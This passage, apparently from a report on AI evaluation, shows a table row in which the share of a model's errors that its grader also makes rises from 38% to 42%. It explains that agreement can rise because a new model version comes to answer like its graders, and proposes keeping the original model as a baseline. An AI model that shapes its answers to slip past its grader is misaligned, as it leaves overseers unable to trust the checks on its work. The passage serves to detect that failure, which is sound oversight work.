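| Model's errors that the grader also makes | 38% | 42% |

The grader has become more accurate and yet catches fewer of the model's errors.

The organisation should keep a copy of the original model and compare its answers on the same cases each time. Otherwise, agreement could rise because a new version of the model answers more like the graders.
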